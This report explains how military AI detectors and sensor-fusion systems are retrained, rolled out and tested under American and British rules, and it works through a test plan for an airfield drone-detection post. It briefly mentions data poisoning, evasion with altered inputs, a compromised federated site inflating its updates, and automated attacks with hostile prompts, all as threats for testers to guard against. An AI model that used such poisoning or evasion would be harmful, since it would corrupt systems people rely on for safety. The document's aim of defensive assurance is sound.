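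To keep a retrained detector from relying on an incidental feature, such as a stripe that appears in many of the new images, developers can limit how many images come from one place or day and record where each came from. They can also digitally add or remove the stripe in test images. If the detector's output changes, it relies on the stripe. Someone has to suspect the stripe before running this test, so it also helps to examine any feature that is common in the new data and rare in the old.

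Scaleout uses federated learning, which trains a model at each site and sends only the changes to the model, not the images, to be combined. This saves bandwidth and keeps secret images where they are, but the team combining the changes cannot inspect the images behind them. If ten sites have equal influence, a compromised site could make its changes ten times larger to offset its one-tenth share. The central software therefore needs to cap the size of each site's changes. Hellander acknowledges that the changes still need to be secured, validated and audited.

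#### Different versions in one fleet

A vehicle that is out of contact cannot receive an update, so in Scaleout's design it keeps using its last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. That is sensible for one vehicle but leaves a fleet with several versions. If each of 20 boats independently has an 80% chance of receiving an update in a given week, the chance that all 20 receive it is about 1%, and on average four will still have the old version.

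Retraining a detector affects sensor fusion because the same confidence score can mean different things in different versions. If detections marked 80% are right 80% of the time in the new version but only 40% in the old one, fusion software that treats them alike will give the old version too much weight. Each detection report therefore needs a version number, and the software needs separate accuracy figures for every version in use.

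West and colleagues warn of a similar problem when units make their own arrangements with local engineers. Two drone teams could end up with incompatible software that nobody has checked. But a fleet with identical models is vulnerable to a common-mode failure. If an enemy finds a pattern that hides its tanks from the current version, a few drones running a different but tested version might still detect them.

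### Releasing an update in stages

Hellander describes testing a new model on a fixed set of labelled examples (a benchmark) and then running it in shadow mode, where it processes the same live data as the current model but its results do not affect any decision. An operator reviews how the two models compare before approving the change.

Shadow mode tests the new model in real conditions without exposing anyone to its mistakes, but when the two models disagree, a person has to find out which is correct, and objects that both miss may never be discovered. It is also slow when targets are rare. If a search passes two mines a day, comparing the models on 100 mines takes 50 days. A navy can speed this up by laying dummy mines in known positions, though the dummies may not resemble an enemy's latest design.

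The next stage is to install the new model on a few vehicles. If two out of 20 receive it, a fault affects about a tenth of the search. Those two should work in varied conditions, because a trial in one calm bay would be too narrow, which was also a problem in the Air Force test.

Every vehicle should also store the last approved model on board so that it can return to that model, a step called rollback, even if the new one fails while the vehicle is out of contact. The developers have to decide in advance what triggers a rollback. A built-in set of test images can detect a corrupted file or a badly compiled model, but not a failure on a kind of object missing from the set.

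Rollback restores a known model, but that model may not work well enough. If the enemy has changed its camouflage, the old model will fail for the same reason it needed updating. When neither version is adequate, it may be safer to turn off automatic recognition and rely on operators or other sensors. That also takes preparation, because a crew that has stopped searching images by hand may no longer do it well.

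### The dispute over changing a tested system

Pierson argues for frequent change because the usual way of buying software freezes a model when officials approve it, which guarantees that it will become obsolete as enemies adapt. She calls this "unilateral disarmament on a schedule" and wants approval to cover retraining and monitoring from the start. West and colleagues propose that an army should be able to produce, check and deploy an update within 24 to 72 hours.

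West and colleagues cite electronic warfare as a precedent, where specialists already update the libraries of radar signals that aircraft use to recognise threats. The comparison shows that a military can issue urgent updates routinely, but it is weaker evidence that retraining detectors is safe. Adding a radar to a library usually leaves the other entries unchanged, while retraining a neural network can change its response to every input.

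That difference is the main reason for caution, because test results from before the retraining no longer prove how the detector will perform. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that NGA has begun to accredit individual models for accuracy, reliability and security, and had approved two at the time. Reviewers could easily fall behind if every retrained version needs new accreditation, but without that requirement, the existing accreditation could soon apply only to a version no longer in use.

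Hellander also distinguishes retraining on the ground, where people can check the result, from retraining during a mission. He says that uncontrolled learning mid-mission creates "serious assurance problems", because nobody has approved the updated model making the decisions. West and colleagues likewise favour making changes between engagements and consider adaptation during contact with the enemy unrealistic with current technology.

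The Patriot failure at Dhahran supports the case for both careful and fast updates, because an incomplete update helped cause it and the corrected software arrived a day too late.

A calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose conditions change every 30 days. After each change, the outdated detector finds 30% of mines, a sound update finds 80%, and a faulty update finds 10%. Nobody notices a faulty update unless it is tested, but testing always detects it, and the navy then keeps the outdated detector. The table gives the average share of mines found over the 30 days, assuming the update is ready on the first day.

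| Share of updates that are faulty | Release at once | Test for four days first | Test for one day first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.5% | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| 10% | 73.0% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 66.3% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 59.0% |

A four-day test is worth the delay only if more than a quarter of updates are faulty. If the test takes one day, the threshold falls to about 8%. Automated tests and ready-made sets of labelled images could shorten testing, and so do more to settle the dispute than a general rule for or against change.

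The calculation includes only missed mines, so it understates the risk of a detector that might direct fire at people. An untested update that makes a detector misclassify ambulances as military lorries could kill civilians within hours, before anyone rolls it back. Manson reports that US officials expect to accept more risk from algorithms at sea, where a missed shot hits water, than in a city. By the same reasoning, a navy might release an update to a mine detector after a day's testing, but an army should test a similar update for much longer before using it for strikes in a town.

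West and colleagues suggest a compromise in which officials set limits in advance, such as the permitted types of model and ranges of input, and authorised units make changes within them. This works for simple adjustments, such as changing a detector's confidence threshold. If testers have measured the false alarms at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, a unit can change the threshold within that range and know roughly what to expect. Limits on model type and input range are not enough for retraining, because two networks of the same type with the same inputs can behave very differently. A retrained model would need limits on its behaviour, such as a maximum rate of false alarms on civilian vehicles.

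Approved tests can cover only conditions that the people who wrote them have seen. A benchmark from before the enemy changed its camouflage can show whether an update has made the detector worse under the old conditions, but not whether it has learned the new pattern. Each time conditions change, testers have to add labelled examples of the new conditions to the test set and keep them out of the training data. When examples are scarce, developers who want to train on every image will compete with testers who need to hold some back.

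## American and British rules for testing military AI

The United States and Britain both require testers to check how military AI behaves outside the conditions its developers planned for. Neither country sets a numerical standard that every system must meet. Each programme sets its own targets, so the strength of the rules depends on who sets the targets and who checks the results. Since 2025 the Pentagon has put more emphasis on fast deployment and cut back the office that oversees its final tests.

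### American guidance on models, systems and users

The Pentagon tests new systems in several ways. Developmental testing helps engineers find and correct faults while they are still building a system. In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions against a realistic opponent. Live-fire testing examines how well the system survives an attack, including a cyber or electronic one, and how much damage its weapons do.

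In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued four frameworks for testing AI. They cover AI models on their own, models built into larger systems, the people who use them, and operational testing. The office presents the frameworks as points to consider when planning a test, so they are advisory and cannot impose a pass mark. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, has a section on the frameworks and is also advisory.

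The frameworks are separate because a model can pass a test on its own and still fail as part of a system, for example when fusion software matches the model's detections to the wrong tracks. A test without the crew could also miss that a display gives no warning when the camera fails.

### What American operational testers must do

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is binding and took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including secret ones. Its procedures focus on supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples. They do not yet apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The manual therefore only partly covers a system such as Maven, because its image detectors learn from labelled examples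 but it also uses a generative language model.

The manual's robustness tests rely mainly on data that the developer has never seen. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second set and share a third set with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, which must have no examples in common with the others. This set must include conditions missing from the training data and allow for false or mistaken inputs.

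This rule addresses the kind of failure the Air Force disclosed in 2021, in which a missile detector failed on images taken from an unfamiliar angle. If the withheld set had included images from overhead, testers could have found the weakness before anyone relied on the program. The withheld set offers less protection with repeated use, because developers who learn which images their model got wrong can adjust the model to those images, making the next score misleadingly high. According to the manual, the withheld set should grow over time, which helps if testers add new conditions as well as more images.

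Under the manual, testers must evaluate the model as part of the whole system, and they "may" also test it alone or under attack. Live-fire tests, however, must include evasion (misleading the model with altered inputs) and data poisoning (tampering with the data behind it). Every test plan must account for surroundings that could push the system beyond its expected limits.

For degraded inputs, testers must combine the real system with simulation, so that they can safely explore how it fails. The manual names several suitable methods:

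- Combinatorial testing works through combinations of conditions systematically. If each of four sensors can be working, degraded or dead, there are 3⁴, or 81, combinations. Nine well-chosen tests can cover every pairing of states for any two sensors, though they may miss a fault that appears only when three sensors are in particular states.
- Fuzz testing feeds the software random and unexpected inputs.
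- Differential testing compares similar programs and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. It cannot reveal an error that both programs share.

The manual has no separate procedure for sensor fusion. Testers must collect data on how well the system uses its sensors to perceive its surroundings, but they do not have to compare the fused result with the result from the best single sensor. A programme could therefore comply without making this comparison, which exposed the main weakness in the camera and lidar experiments.

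Testers must also check whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. On a warship, a test could use a faulty IFF (identification friend or foe) display to see whether the crew can tell an aircraft that isn't replying from a broken receiver.

### Testing after deployment

Under the manual, testing continues once a system is in service. The Department of Defense divides the work among several people:

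- The programme manager decides in advance what will trigger another operational test.
- The testing strategy identifies what to measure again after a change such as a new sensor, a new data feed or a new threat.
- Test plans state when and how often a model is retrained, and which regression tests follow.
- Testers help to provide automatic alerts, a way to return to an earlier version, and "timely detection of data drift".

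The manual does not define "timely", and no single time limit would suit every system. Detecting drift within a week may be soon enough for a mine detector that the Navy updates every few months, but not for one that it updates every six days. Each programme also chooses its own triggers, so one could order a full operational test after retraining while another orders only an automated check.

Testers must also consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to run on different hardware, as Project AMMO does with its mine detectors.

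### Why the manual has no pass mark

The manual requires each testing strategy to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but lets the programme set the required values. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the model finds. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 images in a test contain a missile. A detector that never reports a missile has an accuracy of 99% and a recall of zero, so it would pass a test that required only high accuracy.

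It makes sense to set different performance figures for different systems, because some get more than one attempt at a task. A navy can search the same stretch of seabed twice, so it might accept a detector that misses one mine in five on each pass, provided the second pass catches most of the mines the first one missed. An air-defence crew may get only one chance to identify an aircraft.

The disadvantage is that a programme can choose a target its system already meets, or test the system mostly in easy conditions. The manual guards against the second problem by requiring evidence from the full range of conditions in which forces will use the system. It also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match real operations, but sets no minimum for either measure.

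### What the British directive requires

JSP 936, the British directive on dependable AI, has a wider scope than the American manual. It covers AI from office software to weapons, including reinforcement learning and large language models, but excludes low-risk uses of common office tools. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended practice. The table gives the main points from the UK Ministry of Defence.

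| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the operational design domain | Include cases inside, on and beyond its boundary in the data for the final check |
| Performance | Set targets and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk | Explain how the tests will demonstrate each requirement |
| Enemy action | Analyse threats, including misleading inputs and poisoned data, and report known weaknesses to the person responsible for the risk | Keep the openings for an attack as few as practicable |
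| Changes after deployment | Monitor performance and surroundings, and test old and new behaviour after an update | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions |

The directive asks developers to consider whether systems that might operate outside their intended conditions should "fail safe" or "fail operational". A drone that loses satellite navigation fails safe if it lands, and fails operational if it keeps flying on its motion sensors with a larger position error. Landing may be the better choice over friendly territory but the worse one over enemy territory, so developers have to know the mission before they can decide.

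Developers who adapt a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle for military use also have to identify how military conditions differ from civilian ones. For a self-driving system that combines cameras and lidar, this would mean testing the effects of smoke, dust and deliberate interference as well as ordinary rain and fog. The directive also requires them to consider cascading failures, in which a fault in one system spreads to others.

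### The British approach to pass marks

Under the directive, confidence in a system must match how heavily people rely on it, but the directive explicitly provides no scale of dependability. If AI replaces an existing method, developers must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the directive suggests showing that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent".

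That is a useful minimum, but an overall comparison can hide a weakness. Suppose human analysts find 80% of vehicles in any weather, while a detector finds 90% in clear air and 30% in fog. If fog affects 10% of the test images, the detector finds 84% overall and passes. In a month when fog affects half the images, it finds only 60%. Comparing the detector with the analysts separately in clear air and in fog would reveal the problem.

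The compulsory rules also leave some room for exceptions. A cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement have to assess and manage the extra risk. This is realistic for a new technology, but it means that a system in service may not have passed a test that the directive says it "must" pass. The directive does forbid the ministry from adopting an AI system if there is too much uncertainty about whether it will work properly.

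*Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying the British training cards, describes the directive's second part as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not currently available to the public. The Defence AI Centre, part of the ministry, has published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important guide to how the ministry expects suppliers to design their systems and provide evidence about them. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive. The directive is due for review at least every two years, so the current version, dated November 2024, should be reviewed by November 2026.

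### Who checks British systems

Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects have proper checks. All of them had done so by late 2025, according to a UK Defence Journal (2025) report on the officers' first published review. The organisations' boards must also send a yearly statement of ethical assurance to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, supported by evidence that others can audit.

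Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk. Critical risks go to that same civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the Investments Approvals Committee, and individual organisations handle moderate and minor risks.

The rating is based on the risk that remains if safeguards are in place and working as intended, so it is too low if the safeguards are unreliable. A warship's automatic IFF check before a launch might seem to justify a low rating, but Gettysburg's IFF was failing repeatedly. A second rating that assumed the main safeguard had failed would show how much the first depended on it.

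The directive provides for a separate team to verify a model's performance and recommends independent ethics checks for large or risky projects. It does not create a central office to oversee operational tests. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, the ministry must withdraw it until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

### Cuts to the American testing office

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is independent of the programmes that develop weapons. The office keeps a list of the programmes it oversees and must approve any exception they seek from manual 5000.101.

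In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. He projected savings of $300 million a year and said the change would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 posts. These figures come from a Government Accountability Office report of 30 June 2026, as summarised by Military Times (2026).

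The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about two to nearly four. Staff told GAO they were covering programmes outside their own fields and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. This matters for robustness because staff without that expertise may not notice that a test plan uses unrealistically weak jamming or spoofing.

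The reorganisation also closed the directorate responsible for emerging technologies, although the office set up new units for cyber and space. Congress asked for a report on how the changes affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and had not submitted it by May 2026.

Fast-track programmes receive even less oversight. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route lets the armed services skip some of the usual purchasing steps. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes, and its staff warned that the services could use the route to avoid tests required by law. Manual 5000.101 also applies to the middle tier, so the gap is mainly in who checks compliance. GAO asked Congress to consider adding these programmes to DOT&E's legal mandate.

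GAO concluded that the cuts increase the chance of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Military Times notes that GAO did not confirm any case of a fielded system with an undetected problem.

### The 2026 AI strategy

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy that calls for an "AI first" force and emphasises a wartime footing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that the strategy sets new development timelines and directs the department to measure how much AI helps with missions. The strategy also calls for models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military uses.

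The strategy aims to deploy new AI models within 30 days of release, and it provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board cannot waive operational and live-fire testing, which Congress has written into law. The more detailed rules in manual 5000.101, such as those on withheld test data and monitoring for drift, are department policy. In principle, the board could waive them, and a programme would still have a legal duty to test but fewer rules on how to do it.

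The newest commercial models are mostly generative, and the manual does not yet cover generative AI. Deploying such a model quickly to meet the 30-day aim could therefore bypass the manual's procedures without a waiver.

In its October report, GAO found that the CDAO had supported the responsible use of AI since 2022 but had problems with staffing and with coordination across the department. It recommended that the office address its workforce needs and define members' roles and the frequency of meetings for the forum where officials discuss these issues. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so weak coordination could affect many projects. The office, which reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, now sits lower in the hierarchy, under the department's research and engineering chief. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the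 Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

### A planned evaluation tool

The Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence want a tool that can test new models as companies release them. The defence correspondent Michael Peck reports that the tool would accept models from any supplier and repeatably simulate "operational stress and network degradation". It would also attack the models automatically, including with hostile prompts (instructions written to make a language model misbehave). Proposals were due by 24 March 2026.

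Repeatable tests would let testers put an old and a new model through the same loss of communications and compare the results. The tool would also compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. That could reveal a model that scores well by itself but slows its users down or misleads them.

The tool is also meant to establish what counts as a good score for a particular mission, which the manual leaves open. But simulating network faults isn't enough to test sensor fusion, which would also require sensor faults and false signals. A model that handles missing messages well might still accept a false radar track that arrives on time and in the right format.

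### The dispute over speed and risk

In November 2025 Hegseth announced a new system for buying weapons and said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase goes wrong, such as when equipment arrives with faults. Operational risk is the danger to forces in action, which can grow while they wait for better equipment. For example, a ship's crew with an outdated mine detector is in danger every day that a better one is still being tested.

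Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the testing office "reckless and damaging" and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. Those who argue for speed assume that new equipment is better in the conditions where people will use it. If nobody has tested it there, faster purchasing may only mean that troops discover its faults in battle instead of on the test range.

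Untested weaknesses can also make people rely on a system at the wrong times. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time in clear air and 40% in smoke, and a fifth of the test images contain smoke. Its average accuracy is then 80%. A crew that knows only the average will trust the detector too little in clear air and twice as much as it should in smoke.

The earlier cases show both reactions. Some Centcom staff trusted Maven to flag old records, and in 2003 the Air Force banned Patriot crews from firing without permission. The UK Ministry of Defence wants training to cover a wide variety of situations, including extreme ones, so that users learn how far to trust a system. Trainers can do this well only if testers have already found where the system fails.

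The two sides are partly compatible, because a military can deploy a system with faults that its users know about. At Dhahran, a clear warning about running time would have let Patriot crews work around the clock error until the corrected software arrived. A fast programme could likewise warn users not to rely on a detector in smoke. The Pentagon would then accept some acquisition risk and tell the troops about it, but it would still need enough testers to find and record the system's limits.

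## A test plan for a system that fuses sensors and adapts

American and British rules leave each programme to choose its own pass marks, so testers have to turn "robust" into numbers. The example used here is a surveillance post that watches for small drones around an airfield. Both the post and its test results are invented. Its radar detects moving objects in any weather but can mistake a large bird for a drone. Its infrared camera shows an object's shape and heat but is nearly useless in thick fog. Its radio detector picks up the signals between a drone and its pilot, though a drone flying a stored route may not send any. Software combines the three sensors' data and labels each object "drone", "not a drone" or "unknown".

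### A claim that can fail

The test starts with a claim that a bad result could disprove:

- identification: when a drone weighing 0.25 to 25 kg comes within 2 km, the post labels it correctly within 20 seconds in at least 95% of cases;
- recovery: if a fault or deception begins while the post is tracking a drone, the label is correct again within 15 seconds in at least 95% of cases;
- false reports: the post reports a drone that isn't there no more than once a day on average;
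- weather: clear air, rain of up to 10 mm an hour, or fog with at least 200 m of visibility;
- sensors: all working, the radar jammed, the camera lens dirty, or the radio detector dead;
- deception: none, a false radio signal, or a false radio signal together with a false radar echo.

The time limits are based on the drone's speed and the guards' reaction time. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 2 km in 100 seconds. If the guards need 60 seconds to react, the post has 40 seconds, and the two time limits add up to 35. Without the limit on false reports, a post that labelled every object a drone would pass.

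A narrow claim like this is easier to support than a general one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that they can support claims about a bounded mission, but not broad claims about how a whole system behaves. The paper studied AI agents that choose their own tools and information, which are harder to test than a drone detector, but its main concern still applies to the post. Test results support a claim only if there is a good argument that the test resembled real use. For example, testers who fly a shop-bought quadcopter past the post have to explain why an enemy's drone would look similar on radar.

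### Measuring the fused result

For each fault, testers compare the fused score with the score when nothing is wrong, and with the best single sensor under the same fault:

share of performance kept = fused score with the fault / fused score without it

fusion gain = fused score − best single sensor's score

The table gives the share of drones that the post identifies in time, in clear air and without deception.

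| Sensor state | Fused score | Best single sensor | Share kept | Fusion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 99% | 93% (infrared) | 100% | +6 points |
| Radar jammed | 97% | 93% (infrared) | 98% | +4 points |
| Camera lens dirty | 86% | 91% (radar) | 87% | −5 points |
| Radio detector dead | 98% | 93% (infrared) | 99% | +5 points |

The average fused score is 95%, which just meets the minimum, but the post misses one drone in seven when the lens is dirty. The results should therefore list the lowest score in any condition separately. Similarly, the average fusion gain is 2.5 points, but in one condition the crew would do better to switch the camera off.

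Comparing the fused result with the best single sensor is a strict test, because nobody in the field knows in advance which sensor will be best. A loss of one point might be acceptable in exchange for not having to guess, but a loss of five suggests that the software gives the dirty camera too much weight.

Averages are still useful for locating a weakness. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, averages scores across all scenarios for each kind of change, and across all changes for each scenario. Testers of the post could average the dirty-lens scores over all weathers and the fog scores over all sensor states. If only the dirty-lens average is low, the problem is probably the lens and not the weather.

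Calibration error measures how far the post's stated confidence differs from how often it is right. Testers sort the labels into groups with similar confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of labels in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose 60 of 100 labels have a confidence of 95% and 57 of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 90% and only 24 are right. The first group is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 30 points, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 30, or 12 points.

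This measure also needs a separate value for each condition. Suppose the post states 80% confidence for 100 labels in clear air, of which 95 are right, and for 100 labels in fog, of which 65 are right. The combined error is zero, but the error in each condition is 15 points.

### Response to sudden change: SAIL-ON

The measures so far cover steady conditions, but the claim also covers changes that begin while the post is working. From 2019 to 2023, DARPA ran a programme on this problem called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. According to its summary page, DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, AI copes badly with conditions troops commonly meet, such as an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

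*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which evaluators gave the same series of tasks to an adaptive program and to a baseline that could not adapt. They changed something at a point not disclosed to the adaptive program and kept it changed. They then recorded whether the adaptive program reported the change and how well both programs performed afterwards, and repeated the trial with the change at different points.

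The ten teams that built programs did not know what the changes would be, and six separate teams designed the tests. By the end, each program had to handle eight types of change in three settings and a military one. In chess, for example, the opponent might try a new opening, rooks and bishops might swap places, or captured pieces might return to the game.

The main measures, given by Holder and colleagues and in DARPA's *Program Metrics*, are:

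| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correct detection | Trials with a report after the change and none before it / all trials |
| Detection delay | Average number of tasks between the change and the report, in correctly detected trials only |
| False alarms of change | Trials with a report before the change / all trials |
| Reaction | Adaptive program's score after the change / baseline's score before it |
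| Improvement | Adaptive program's score after the change / (that score + baseline's score after the change) |

Suppose the enemy starts using drones that send no radio signals. A fixed version of the post drops from 90% to 60%, while an adaptive version drops to 81%. The adaptive version's reaction score is 81/90, or 0.90, and its improvement score is 81/(81 + 60), or 0.57. An improvement score of 0.5 would mean that adapting made no difference.

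Two of these measures can mislead if read alone. The detection delay leaves out missed changes, so a program that notices only one change in ten, but notices it immediately, has a very short delay. The reaction score compares the adaptive program with the baseline's earlier score instead of the program's own earlier score, so a program that drops from 95% to 80% gets a perfect 1.0 if the baseline started at 80%.

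*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that a program could perform well after a change without detecting it. The program played Monopoly in trials of 100 games and won 76% of the time when the game was unchanged. In one group of hard changes, it detected 48% of the changes and won only 29% of games, while its best competitor detected 24% and won 43%. In another group, it detected 32% of the changes but won 82% of games. Some changes made no difference to its strategy, and it lost after others even when it detected them.

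Holder and colleagues also report that programs adapted little better when they could describe what had changed. Anyone testing the post should therefore measure detection and performance separately, and not treat an alarm as proof that the system has recovered.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives a program 1 for completing the mission, 0.5 for recognising a change and aborting, and 0 for failing. A program that aborts every mission therefore averages 0.5, as does one that completes half its missions and loses friendly troops in the rest. A single score for the post would likewise hide the difference between answering "unknown" and giving a mixture of right and wrong labels, so its results should list the shares of right, wrong and "unknown" answers separately.

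The SAIL-ON experiment most like the drone post used sensors in people's homes. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues (2025) used recordings from motion, door, light and temperature sensors in four homes, and software had to work out from them what the resident was doing. On a randomly chosen day between the 30th and the 50th, the evaluators introduced a change, such as switching off five to seven sensors in one room. The detection method calculated how improbable each new record was under a model of the normal home and checked for a lasting shift. It outperformed an established method on all eight types of change.

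The experiment also gave the software its running accuracy after every prediction. A drone post rarely gets feedback on whether it was right, so it may take longer to detect a change.

### Setting the change alarm

A more sensitive alarm detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose the post checks once a second whether its sensors agree as well as usual. In normal conditions 10% of these checks fail, and after a fault 90% do. The post raises an alarm after a set number of failed checks in a row.

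| Odd checks needed | Average time to detect the fault | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 seconds | 18.5 minutes |
| 4 | 5.2 seconds | 3.1 hours |
| 5 | 6.9 seconds | 31 hours |
| 6 | 8.8 seconds | 13 days |

Waiting for six odd checks instead of three takes about five seconds longer and makes false alarms a thousand times rarer. This still fits within the 15 seconds allowed for recovery, but leaves only about six seconds to correct the label. These figures assume the checks are independent. A passing shower could make several look odd in a row, so real false alarms would be more frequent.

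If a milder fault makes only 30% of checks look odd, the six-check rule needs 33 minutes on average to detect it, so testers should include weak faults as well as total failures. Similarly, in the smart-home experiment, the changes that were hardest to adapt to tended to be easier to detect because they caused a larger drop in performance.

### Learning without forgetting: L2M

DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) programme, which began in 2018, dealt with slower adaptation, in which a system learns new tasks throughout its working life. In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) tested five systems in simulated settings, including driving, drone flight and searching a house for objects.

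Each simulated lifetime alternated between learning blocks, in which the system trained on one task, and evaluation blocks, in which testers measured its performance on the tasks. In some lifetimes, testers put all the training for a task into one long block. In others, they split it into short blocks and shuffled them, because the order of tasks in service is unpredictable.

The researchers used five measures:

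- performance maintenance: the later score on a task minus the score when the system first learned it;
- backward transfer: the score on an old task after learning a new one, divided by the score before;
- forward transfer: the score on a task the system has not yet trained on, after learning a different one, divided by the score before;
- relative performance: the system's performance compared with that of a specialist trained on one task;
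- sample efficiency: how quickly the system learns, compared with the same specialist.

A system passed on performance maintenance if it scored above 0, a strict standard because any average loss on an old task counted as a failure. It passed on the other measures if it scored above 1. Forgetting was the most common weakness. Only three of 18 configurations passed on performance maintenance, while 13 passed on forward transfer. Across all measures, the systems met 52 of 90 thresholds according to the paper's text, or 45 of 85 according to a table caption.

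Improving one measure often made another worse. The driving system had a setting that protected what it had already learned by resisting changes to its network. When the researchers cut this protection to a tenth, performance maintenance rose from −2.7 to 0.3. They had expected this, because strong protection can preserve skills the system has only half learned. But sample efficiency fell from 7.1 to 3.2, and the statistical evidence was stronger for this loss than for the gain. A developer who reported only performance maintenance would hide the loss in sample efficiency.

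Baker and colleagues also tried to measure whether systems recovered faster as they gained experience. The measure did not work because some systems never returned to their earlier performance, and scores varied so much that it was hard to tell when the others had recovered. The researchers recommend simple measures and a fixed threshold for each setting.

The post's recovery time follows that advice:

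recovery time = time when the label becomes correct and stays correct for 10 seconds − time when the fault began

Recovery time runs from the fault rather than the alarm, because the drone keeps flying between the two. A trial with no recovery counts as a failure. If the label recovers after five seconds in eight of ten trials and never recovers in the other two, the average for the recovered trials is five seconds, but the post has failed in 20% of cases.

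### What later work has added

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) combines performance before and after a change, final performance, recovery time and the amount recovered into one score. It reports the immediate drop in performance separately, which preserves the distinction between robustness and resilience. A combined score is useful for ranking methods, but the post also needs its separate limits.

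One paper tested three learning methods in a simple simulated grid and found that their ranking depended on what had changed, and none was best for every change. The paper also compared a selection of earlier studies and found that none had tested a change in how the system observes its surroundings, which is the most important kind of change for a post that depends on sensors.

Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues set a more ambitious goal in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*. They argue that a fully developed system should get better at handling adverse events each time it meets them, as the immune system does. Testers could repeat the same fault a week later and check whether the system recovers faster. This is close to the measure that failed in L2M, so the test would need many repetitions. A system that keeps learning in service also becomes less and less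 like the version that testers approved.

### How many flights the claim needs

If the post's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent flights all succeed is pⁿ. To show a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, testers need enough flights that a post with a rate of exactly 95% would have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

They therefore need 59 flights without a failure. For a minimum of 99%, the same calculation gives 299.

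Three weather types, four sensor states and three levels of deception make 36 combinations. The table gives the number of flights needed to test them all and the chance that a post with a true success rate of 99.9% in every condition would pass.

| Minimum success rate | Failures allowed per condition | Flights per condition | Flights for 36 conditions | Chance that the very good post passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
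| 95% | 0 | 59 | 2,124 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 93 | 3,348 | 86% |
| 99% | 0 | 299 | 10,764 | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 1 | 473 | 17,028 | 5% |

The zero-failure plan uses the fewest flights, but it rejects most good systems because a single chance failure in 2,124 flights is enough to fail one. Allowing one failure per condition takes 58% more flights and gives the very good post a fair chance of passing. Under either plan, a condition with a true rate below 95% has at most a 5% chance of passing. One failed condition fails the post, so adding conditions doesn't weaken the confidence.

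Testers have to choose the plan before they start. If they aim for 59 flights without a failure but extend the test to 93 after one failure, a post with a true rate of 95% has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The flights also have to be independent. Suppose a team makes ten flights a day for six days with the same drone and pilot, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.2. The 60 flights then contain about as much information as

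60 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 21 independent flights

If all the flights succeed, they show a success rate of about 87%, not 95%. Changing the drone, pilot, route and time of day between flights reduces the problem.

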